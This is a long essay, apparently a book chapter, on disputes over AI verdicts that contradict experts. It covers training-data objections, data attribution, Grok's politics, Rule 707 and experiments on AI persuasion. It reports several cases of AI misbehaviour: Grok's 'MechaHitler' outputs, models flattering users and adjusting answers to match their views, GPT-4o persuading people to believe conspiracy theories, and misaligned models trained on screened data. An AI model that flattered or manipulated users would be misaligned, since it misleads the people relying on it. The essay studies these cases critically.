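The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction from it, scientists also have to assume other things, such as that their instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but scientists can't tell which by logic alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951 and argued that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis.

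Astronomers have been both right and wrong to blame an assumption, rather than a theory, for a failed prediction. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. He later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's accounted for the orbit in 1915. Le Verrier's reasoning was respectable in both cases because he told astronomers where to look.

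Suppose the regulator looks at a tenth country and finds no extra deaths among people who eat the preservative. The AI may be wrong, but its supporters could say that doctors in that country record heart disease differently, or that people there eat too little packaged bread for the effect to show. If the regulator did find extra deaths, the maker could offer similar excuses.

### What counts as a good instrument

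People could avoid much of this if they could first establish that the AI was a good instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins explained in *Changing Order* (1985) why that can be difficult. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that his large aluminium cylinders had detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To tell whose detectors worked, physicists had to know whether there were waves to find, but to know that, they needed a detector that worked. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

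The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists had ways out of it. Weber's critics fed artificial pulses into their detectors to show that the detectors could pick up a signal. They also found plain mistakes in his work. He had once reported matching signals from his detector and another laboratory's, but the recordings were about four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones. Collins answered that the artificial pulses were a fair test only if real waves resembled them. Most physicists had stopped believing Weber by the late 1970s. The gravitational waves that other detectors first registered in 2015 were far too weak for his cylinders to have picked up.

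An AI's record on old questions serves the same purpose as the artificial pulses. It shows that the AI can find answers that somebody already knows, but a doubter can always ask whether the new question is similar enough to the old ones.

### Four rounds over the bread

The preservative's maker might first object that the AI learned from thousands of articles by campaigners against additives. The AI company then trains a smaller model without those articles and has it analyse the same hospital and sales records. The smaller model also concludes that the preservative is deadly.

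The maker then objects that the company chose which articles to remove, and would have missed newspaper stories that repeat the campaigners' claims. So a university draws up its own list of articles to remove, the company trains another small model without them, and the answer is the same. In the third round, the maker objects that the human raters may have rewarded alarming answers. The university hires new raters, the company repeats the fine-tuning, and the answer is the same again.

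In the fourth round, the maker says something must be wrong with the company's whole method, because a properly trained AI would never condemn a preservative that people have eaten safely for twenty years. The company points to the AI's excellent record on questions that trials later settled. The maker replies that success on those questions is no evidence that the AI can judge a slow harm like this one.

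The last point and the first three objections are fair. But in the claim about a properly trained AI, the maker is using the disputed conclusion as the evidence that the training was bad, so any AI that reached this conclusion would count as badly trained.

The company could have been just as stubborn. If the first small model had found the preservative safe, the company could have said that small models miss faint signals, or that the filter had removed good toxicology research along with the campaign material.

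Suppose a regulator began by giving the AI's conclusion a 10 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that each retrained model had a 90 percent chance of reporting that the preservative is harmful if it is, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. Each of the three results then triples the odds that the conclusion is true. The odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 27 to 9, which is a probability of 75 percent.

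This is correct only if the models' errors are independent. All three models analysed the same hospital records. If one country changed how it records heart disease, that could have skewed all three results, and three results with the same possible flaw count for little more than one. If they count as exactly one, the odds are 3 to 9 and the regulator's probability should be 25 percent. The toxicologist who asks about that country therefore has a better objection than any of the maker's four.

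### Why outsiders can't retrain the model

The company in this story was unusually cooperative. The obvious test is to retrain the model without the suspect data, and researchers have done this with small models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The resulting models performed much worse on that subject and about as well as before on others.

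To retrain one of the largest models, a critic needs a great deal of computing and the original data, which the company may keep secret for commercial or legal reasons. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing to train GPT-4, released in 2023, cost 78 million dollars.

One retraining may not be enough, either. Suppose a critic suspects five sources, and two of them repeat the same false claim. Removing only one of them would change nothing, because the model would learn the claim from the other. To be sure of catching every such overlap, the critic would have to try all 32 combinations of keeping or removing the five sources. At 78 million dollars each, that would cost about 2.5 billion dollars. Training also involves randomness, so a small change in an answer might be due to chance, and the critic would have to repeat the runs to find out.

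After removing the campaigners' articles, the critic would have to decide what else to remove, such as a medical paper that cites them. Two honest people could disagree about that paper, and each would regard the other's model as contaminated by bad data or crippled by missing data.

### Estimating what a document did

Data attribution is a cheaper approach. Researchers try to calculate how an answer would have changed without a particular document, and they don't retrain the model to do it. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought one well-known method, influence functions, from statistics into modern machine learning in 2017. The estimated change in the answer after removing one document is:

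change = g × H⁻¹ × d ÷ n

Here g measures how the answer would change if each of the model's weights moved slightly, and d measures how the model's error on that document would change. H measures how steeply the error on all the data rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and n is the number of documents.

A model with one weight, the average of 100 readings, shows how the formula works. The average is 5, and one of the readings is 15. For this model, g and H are both 1, and d is the average minus the reading, or −10. The formula predicts that removing the reading will change the average by −10 ÷ 100, or −0.1. The true change is −0.101.

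The estimate can fail badly when someone removes a lot of data at once. If half of the readings are 10 and half are 0, the average is again 5. If someone removes all the tens, the sum of their individual estimates predicts that the average will fall to 2.5, but it falls to 0. The method is therefore weakest for a critic who suspects that a whole body of literature is slanted, because that critic wants to remove a large group.

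For a language model, H would be a table with billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2021 that influence estimates for deep networks were often fragile, but in 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the answer rather than its wording, and the influence was spread over many passages. If the influence on the bread conclusion is spread out in the same way, no single article produced it.

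In 2024, Google researchers traced facts through the training data of a model with 8 billion weights and found that the most influential passages were often not the ones that stated the fact. In 2025, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom described a method that predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly in small models and in fine-tuning. But the method requires replaying the training run in detail, which an outsider can't do without the company's help.

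Even a perfect method for tracing how training data influenced an AI's conclusion would not settle whether the conclusion was correct. It might show that campaigners' articles had pushed the AI towards that conclusion, but the articles could have been right.

### When the data do mislead

A model can learn something false from accurate records. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, but this was because doctors knew they were in danger and treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to send low-risk patients home, some patients with asthma could have died. The researchers found the problem because they could read the model's rules, which nobody can do with a large language model.

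Something similar could have happened with the preservative. People who already have heart disease may eat more packaged bread because they are too tired to cook, and a model could mistake this effect of the disease for its cause.

Political slant is easier to demonstrate. Timoneda cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a popular political questionnaire. But he also cites Barmettler, who had models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums and found that most of them came out as moderates there, even though their questionnaire answers leaned left. The amount of slant therefore depends on how people measure it, and none of these tests shows whether it came from the text or from the raters. A left-leaning answer about tax rates also doesn't show that the model is wrong about how many people a preservative kills.

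Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. People therefore have a real reason to worry about training data, even after it has been screened.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the data

In June 2025 an X user complained that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had said violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

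Musk wanted to fix this by changing the training data. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* quotes his plan to have the next version of Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then to retrain on the result. He thought any model trained on uncorrected data contained too much garbage. He also asked users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, and some sent in Holocaust denial.

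Training data do contain a great deal of rubbish, as Musk said, and every developer tries to remove some of it. But he wanted to use Grok to identify the errors just after he had rejected its judgement. If Grok was reliable enough to correct all human knowledge, he should have given some credence to its answer about violence. Otherwise, somebody would have to check its corrections against another source, and people would then argue about that source.

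That summer, outsiders could document changes to Grok's instructions but not to its training data. PolitiFact recounts that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI explained to Fortune (2025) that changing the instructions lets a company alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

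The New York Times measured the effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions xAI had used at different times. Under the May instructions, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July instructions, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. This doesn't strictly contradict the answer that had annoyed Musk, since one side could commit more attacks and the other kill more people. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025).

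A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers, much like those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Since only the instructions differed, much of the public version's slant evidently came from a few sentences that xAI had written. People could find this out without seeing the training data.

Grok was also hard to control through its instructions. Within days of the July change, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the wording about political incorrectness, then brought it back on 15 July. The Decoder reported that Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question, although its instructions didn't tell it to. xAI later said this had stopped.

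### Later versions of Grok

Timoneda's audit compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. In scripted conversations, a supposed user revealed some political views and then asked about abortion. The audit scored the answers from 0, the most opposed to abortion, to 10. When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to match the user's views, and its answers to strong liberals averaged as high as 9.2. Grok 4.3's answers to strong liberals scored between 3.9 and 4.7, but its answers to conservatives still matched their views, averaging 0.83 for strong conservatives.

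Anyone who counted refusals as neutral would have missed most of this, because the overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI had caused the change deliberately or by accident. Nobody can repeat the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

On climate change, Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 when the user was strongly sceptical. The same weights produced both results, so bad information in the training text can't explain the gap by itself. The model could give the consensus view, but moved away from it to suit the user.

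The closest public thing to Musk's rewritten corpus is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, which launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates whether each sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten Republicans' biographies seemed more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of Democrats' did.

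The politicians' voting records suggest an explanation for this other than favouritism towards Republicans. The more conservative a politician was, the further right their biography appeared to slant, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians were further left and those of the most conservative were further right, perhaps because the model writes about each politician as their supporters would. Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action committee got no measurable extra help.

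Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their program can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. They also measured Grokipedia against Wikipedia, and someone who thinks Wikipedia is slanted could say Grokipedia had corrected it. The comparison with voting records is harder to dismiss, because the records don't come from either encyclopedia. Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so one model's slant may end up in another's answers.

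### The "woke AI" order

The US government took up the complaint about bias in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be kept out and cites, among other complaints, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

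Companies can comply with the order by disclosing such things as their system prompts, specifications and test results, without opening or rewriting their training data. On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that Reuters summarized as requiring vendors to measure political bias. Agencies had until March 2026 to add the requirements to their purchasing procedures.

Judging models by their answers makes sense because a buyer can test those. But officials still have to decide which answers are neutral, and a company can lose a contract if officials disagree with its choices. The company therefore has a financial reason to produce answers that the current administration likes, whatever the data support. A later administration could use the same two principles to demand different answers.

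Accusations about training data can reduce trust even when nobody has tested them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits make a country poorer. Each discussed that view with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The warning reduced the average change in opinion by 23 percent, or by 28 percent when it also mentioned the supposed politics of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

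Democrats and Republicans were each warned that the same model's training data favoured the other party, and both groups became more doubtful. The data can hardly have favoured both parties, so at least one group became more doubtful for a bad reason. A third of the people who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the stronger version of the warning. Those who saw the stronger version also wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

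### Training data in court

Disputes over training data can't go on forever in court, because the court has to reach a verdict. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably. If the expert used an AI, the other side can challenge its use too. But it isn't clear that the rule applies when someone who only ran a face-recognition program reports its result.

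A committee of judges and lawyers, chaired by federal judge Jesse Furman, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) gives the original text, which would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the same requirements as an expert's testimony, with an exemption for simple scientific instruments.

Under the note that accompanies the rule, judges should consider, among other things, whether the training data are "sufficiently representative to render an accurate output for the population involved". This is a good question to ask about face recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

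A dispute over training data can also go on without end, because no data set matches one person in every respect. Suppose a widow sues the bread company and offers the AI's analysis as evidence. The company's lawyers could say that her husband was older than most people in the records, or diabetic, or from a region that the records barely cover. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided this problem by measuring the face-analysis programs' errors on the group in question, which anyone with suitable photographs could do without seeing the training data.

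The note says that if nobody can explain how an AI reached its result, judges should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. A party could still show reliability by having an expert explain how the AI was trained and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. Judges should also consider whether the tests resembled the case and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. The widow would struggle to produce validation studies, because nobody has a set of known correct answers about slow harms from preservatives to test the AI against.

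### Arguments over Rule 707

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, as well as testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Proskauer reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence presented without expert witnesses, especially in criminal cases.

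Some critics shared the committee's aim but disliked the draft. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the draft would encourage unreliable evidence rather than keep it out. Criminal defence lawyers, whose clients have the most to lose from a bad face match, asked for a pause to consider the effects on life and liberty (NACDL, 2026). Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for an AI or whether good validation tests could be enough.

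The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new version, set out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), covers "artificial intelligence" rather than all machines and requires advance notice to the other side. Ordinarily an expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee decided not to publish this version for comment until it had consulted technical experts.

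It scheduled that discussion for 15 October 2026, according to LexVisio (2026). One question was whether the country needed the rule at all, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains. Rule 707 is still not in force, and the revised version would first have to go through another round of public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

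Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend this rule and its exceptions to what an AI told them. The committee had thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit for AI, because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI.

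Much depends on who has to prove what. Under Rule 707, the person who offers the AI's output must show that it is reliable, so unresolved doubt helps the opponent. Under the committee's draft rule on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI, someone who calls a video fake must produce evidence of that before the other side has to show that it is probably genuine. A lawyer therefore can't delay a trial just by saying that any video might be fake.

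### A challenge that can be answered

A challenge to training data is useful when the challenger says in advance what result would settle it. The toxicologist could say that if removing the data from the country that changed its records lowers the AI's estimate from 3,000 deaths a year to under 500, the change in records explains most of the finding. If the estimate stays above 2,000, she will drop the objection. If it falls in between, both sides will have more work to do.

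She should also say what she accepts, for instance that the other eight countries' records are sound. Otherwise, if she lost, she could blame those records and restart the dispute. The AI company can invent excuses as easily as the maker can, so it should make a matching promise and say which result would lead it to withdraw its claim.

Somebody also has to be able to run the test. A critic who demands a complete retraining without any text influenced by campaigners is asking for a test that nobody will ever run. Critics who lack access to the data may have good grounds for suspicion but no means of designing a test. They can still ask for something specific, such as a separate estimate for each country. The industry alliance in the Six Cities dispute had a fair case for seeing the data, but its case would have been more convincing if it had said which findings would make it accept the new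 limits.

Musk could have made his complaint about Grok in this form by choosing a database of political violence, a starting year and a rule for classifying attackers, and then counting the deaths on each side. People would have argued about the classification, but they could have done so before anyone knew the totals, and nobody would have had to rewrite the corpus of human knowledge.

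## How people respond when an AI contradicts them

Most people who hear that an AI has called the preservative deadly will read about it on a phone, perhaps argue with a chatbot for a few minutes, and then believe it or not, without designing a test. Researchers have run many experiments on exchanges like this. In most of them, people move some of the way towards the view of an AI that contradicts them, although political loyalties can weaken the effect.

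### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

If people simply refused to believe unwelcome answers from an AI, believers in conspiracy theories should be among the hardest to persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether an AI could persuade 2,190 Americans who believed in one. Each described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words and rated how strongly they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the best models, received the description and rating and tried to change the person's mind over three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average.

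Belief fell by about 20 percent and stayed lower for at least two months. Someone who began at 80 on the 100-point scale would typically have ended at about 64, still believing the theory but less firmly. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false, so participants were moving towards the truth, on subjects where many psychologists had expected facts not to change people's minds. But they had agreed to take part in a study, so the average doesn't include believers who would close the window as soon as a chatbot disagreed.

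The AI seems to persuade people mainly through facts. In a follow-up with 1,297 people, *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways, and the effect persisted in most of them. The main exception was a version in which the AI had to argue without facts or evidence.

Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people thought they were talking to a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, leading some of them to think they were talking to a human. Before the test, it was possible that people listened because they thought a machine had no side, or that they would listen more to a human. Esther Boissin, who led the test, told PsyPost in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that theories of motivated reasoning predict that the speaker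 should matter, because people resist messages from sources they distrust.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) repeated the comparison for theories about health, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When the experimenters presented the chatbot as a human, they slowed its replies to make this believable. They concluded that the chatbot worked despite people seeing it as an AI, not because of it. So a dislike of machines may reduce an AI's influence but not eliminate it.

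Beliefs closely tied to people's identity can shift too. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports this effect even for theories backed by centuries of religious and ethnic loyalty. Carnegie Mellon University, where Costello works, reports that the AI has also reduced belief in theories about recent events, so it doesn't depend on repeating old debunkings.

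An AI can persuade people without their recognising whether what it says is true. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. Without its usual safeguards, the model was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that the truth has some advantage, but only when the AI is instructed to be accurate, so a little stubbornness is sensible for people who can't see its instructions.

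### Knowing that it is an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether people discount a message when they are told that an AI wrote it. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an AI had written it, others saw one saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The argument shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although 94.6 percent of the people who saw one believed the label. Many participants probably had no firm opinion on the policy beforehand, so the experiment is better evidence about persuasion than about contradiction.

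Other labelling studies did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds because of it. In another experiment in the survey, people considered an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, yet they rated its advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it.

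Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a similar gap between what people think of an AI and what they do. They asked 240 people to rank three drug-company stocks, discuss the ranking with an AI that argued for a different or similar order, and rank them again. People whose first rankings differed most from the AI's moved the most towards it, but judged its advice less correct than others did. They moved more partly because people who already agreed with the AI could not move any closer. There was also no correct ranking, since the researchers chose stocks that a sensible investor could rank in any order. Still, asking people only whether the AI's advice was correct would have missed much of its influence.

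On some subjects, people may prefer to hear an opposing view from a machine. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that people resist such views less when they come from a chatbot, because they think it is less biased than a person and less intent on persuading them.

### Whose AI it is

People's reactions to a fact-check can depend more on which AI wrote it than on the fact that an AI wrote it. On X, users can ask Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1.67 million such requests and then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the AI's fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when the researchers named the AI, reactions split by party for Grok and not for Perplexity.

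Musk's public attempts to correct Grok's politics may have led people to treat it as partisan. They also had some reason to distrust its verdicts. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's public version agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity did 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent. When both chatbots rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false 13.6 percent of the time.

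An AI with opposing political views can still change people's minds. In two experiments with 705 people, researchers set up chatbots with different political leanings and had them check news headlines. Afterwards, people trusted true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot's politics clashed with their own. The clash mattered mainly for true headlines that were also far from the reader's politics, because a politically distant chatbot raised trust in them less. It did not affect how well the chatbots reduced belief in false headlines. However, people also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong.

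University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two online experiments in which 370 social media users in the United States and Britain saw true and false news posts with a fact-check from an AI, one from a human, or none. The AI's checks reduced belief in false news more than the human ones did, mainly among progressives. The headline overstates the political divide, though. Conservatives reacted about the same to AI and human checks, so they did not single out the AI for rejection, and they paid more attention to the reputation of the news source. The news dated from 2020 and 2022, and people may have pictured something quite different from today's chatbots when they read that an AI had checked a post.

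Much of this distrust depends on what people hear about an AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions, a warning that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party weakened the chatbot's effect but left most of it intact.

### When the verdict is an accusation

People resist some AI verdicts more than others. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 373 people read short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, and judged whether the writers were lying. They also saw verdicts that the experimenters had made up and attributed to an AI lie detector. The experimenters told half of the participants that the detector was right 89 percent of the time and the other half that it was right 54 percent of the time, and the verdicts matched these figures.

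The AI and the participants rated each statement on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). When the more accurate AI called a statement a lie, participants rated it about 17 points closer to true than the AI had. When it called a statement true, they rated it only about 3 points closer to a lie. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people generally assume others are honest, and that they are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying.

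When people departed from the lie-detecting AI's advice, their judgments became less accurate. Given one true statement and one lie, the accurate AI would rate the true one as more believable 90 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the people it advised. Since people without help usually do little better than a coin toss, they seem to have got about two-thirds of the benefit they would have got by copying the AI. Even those who knew it was 89 percent accurate rated their own lie detection, on average, as slightly better than the AI's.

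The paper's most striking claim, that people departed further from the AI when it was more confident, is weaker than it sounds because the gap would grow with the AI's confidence even if that confidence had no effect on them. For example, someone who ignored the AI and put every statement at 10 would be 15 points from a verdict of −5 and 55 points from a verdict of −45. Among people with the accurate AI, the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, did not change significantly with confidence.

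The AI's conclusion about bread is also an accusation against a company that people have bought from for years and against officials they expected to protect them. Nobody has tested whether people would resist the conclusion for the same reason.

In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) studied accusations that suit one side's politics. In some stories, a reliable AI finds that a loan manager rejects unusually many same-sex couples. In others, it finds that a judge rules unusually often against companies sued over pollution damage. Across three experiments, 804 people said whether they trusted the AI and whether somebody should act on its finding.

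Liu and Moore found that people were more willing to act on findings that fit their politics, regardless of their general attitude toward AI. In the first experiment, 201 mostly left-leaning participants were on average more willing to act on findings that suited liberals than on those that suited conservatives. This gap was about 0.3 points smaller, on a five-point scale, for participants who were 1.25 points further right on a seven-point political scale. There was no clear effect on trust. In the second experiment, with 301 people, the effects on willingness to act and on trust were both about 0.2 points. Liberals showed the stronger effect, although Liu and Moore had expected conservatives to.

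These effects are small, and average support for acting was close to four out of five. Someone could also believe everything the AI had found and still see no reason to investigate, because a judge who hears unusual cases can make statistically unusual rulings.

### Misreading an AI's record

People who dislike AI may also misread evidence that should lead them to trust it. In Hemesath and Tepe (2025), *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Germans compared an AI with humans using tables that are easy to misread. In one table, 348 people were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied when clerks handled their parking permits, while 202 were satisfied and 41 dissatisfied when an AI did. The clerks satisfied more applicants, but the AI satisfied a larger percentage of the applicants it handled, 83 percent against 78.

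In this study of 1,692 people, those with the strongest feelings about AI were about 20 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited them than people who saw the same numbers with neutral labels. They were more than 20 points less likely to when the answer didn't suit them. People who admired AI showed this bias too, misreading tables in which the humans did better. Most people's feelings were milder, so the typical effect would be smaller.

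A second study, of 2,464 people, found similar effects for self-driving cars. When the table was about predicting which prisoners would reoffend, an unwelcome answer made people worse at reading it, but a welcome answer did not make them better. People's support for stricter government regulation of AI had a much less consistent effect than whether they liked AI.

The AI in the bread example depends heavily on its track record, which someone who finds AI sinister would tend to misread. A simple remedy may be to show people the record as percentages instead of leaving them to work these out. Showing the percentages substantially reduced a similar bias in the British experiment on Muslim prayer rooms.

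### Small stakes and familiar answers

Hardly anyone in these experiments had much to lose by believing the AI. Loconte and colleagues paid their participants £1.80 each, and no insurance claim depended on the answers. Giving up a conspiracy theory in a private chat can be uncomfortable, but the believer's friends don't have to find out. The toxicologist who approved the preservative would have to change her mind in front of her colleagues. Freelancers hid their use of AI from a possible employer, which suggests that an audience matters. High stakes could also make people more willing to listen. A parent who thinks the AI has only a one in ten chance of being right about the preservative can still switch to another loaf for a few pence.

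The answers were also familiar. When GPT-4 told someone that the moon landings were real, it was repeating what almost every expert already said, and the person could look it up. The AI in the bread example contradicts the experts, and its evidence consists of faint signals in nine countries' records, which it can't turn into the specific, checkable facts that made the conspiracy conversations work. Someone who changed their mind about the moon landings after eight minutes of facts might not do so for an AI that only asks them to trust its analysis of the data.

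None of the experiments used a real superhuman AI. The closest was the invented lie detector, which was presented as more accurate than people, who are right only about 70 percent of the time even with the best established techniques. Participants saw its accuracy as a number on a screen and had about 15 minutes to get used to it. People who had spent years watching an AI settle disputes correctly might defer to it much more, or they might defer on everything except the few subjects they cared about most, a pattern no short experiment could detect.

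### Which AI people choose

In an experiment, the researcher decides which AI people talk to. Elsewhere, someone who dislikes an answer can ask another one.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the details. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The experimenters had told the chatbot to validate the opinions of some participants and question those of others. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used models from three companies.

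People preferred the flattering chatbots and chose to use them. They thought these chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, although the experimenters had given both a slant. Talking to a flattering chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeing one had the opposite effect, even though they considered it biased. If people have to listen to an AI, they can therefore learn something from it even when they dismiss it as unfair.

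The third experiment tested the effects of flattery and information separately. One-sided facts were the main reason opinions became more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. An AI could in principle present unwelcome facts pleasantly.

In one of the two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those given a flattering AI came away feeling more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues warn that companies that train their models on users' ratings will end up rewarding flattery. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third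 experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people, and reports that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

The results on bias differ from Rathje's, though. People called the flattering AI objective about as often as the more critical one, around 7 or 8 percent of the time. They may be less inclined to see an AI as biased when it advises them on a quarrel than when it discusses abortion.

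A later experiment suggests that people dislike contradiction more than they want extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same OpenAI model different instructions. The table shows how often three of the versions agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how often they answered factual questions correctly after a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer.

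| Instructions to the AI | Agreed with the user's opinion | Right after the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then discussed subjects such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to improve their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version with no instructions. The most flattering version did no better than the one without instructions, which already flattered people a good deal. They may not have wanted more flattery than that. Only about fifty people used each version in each study, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest difference.

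The accurate version changed people's minds about as often as the other versions did, but it was more likely to make people less confident. It was also respectful, as its instructions required. An honest AI may be slightly less popular even when it is polite.

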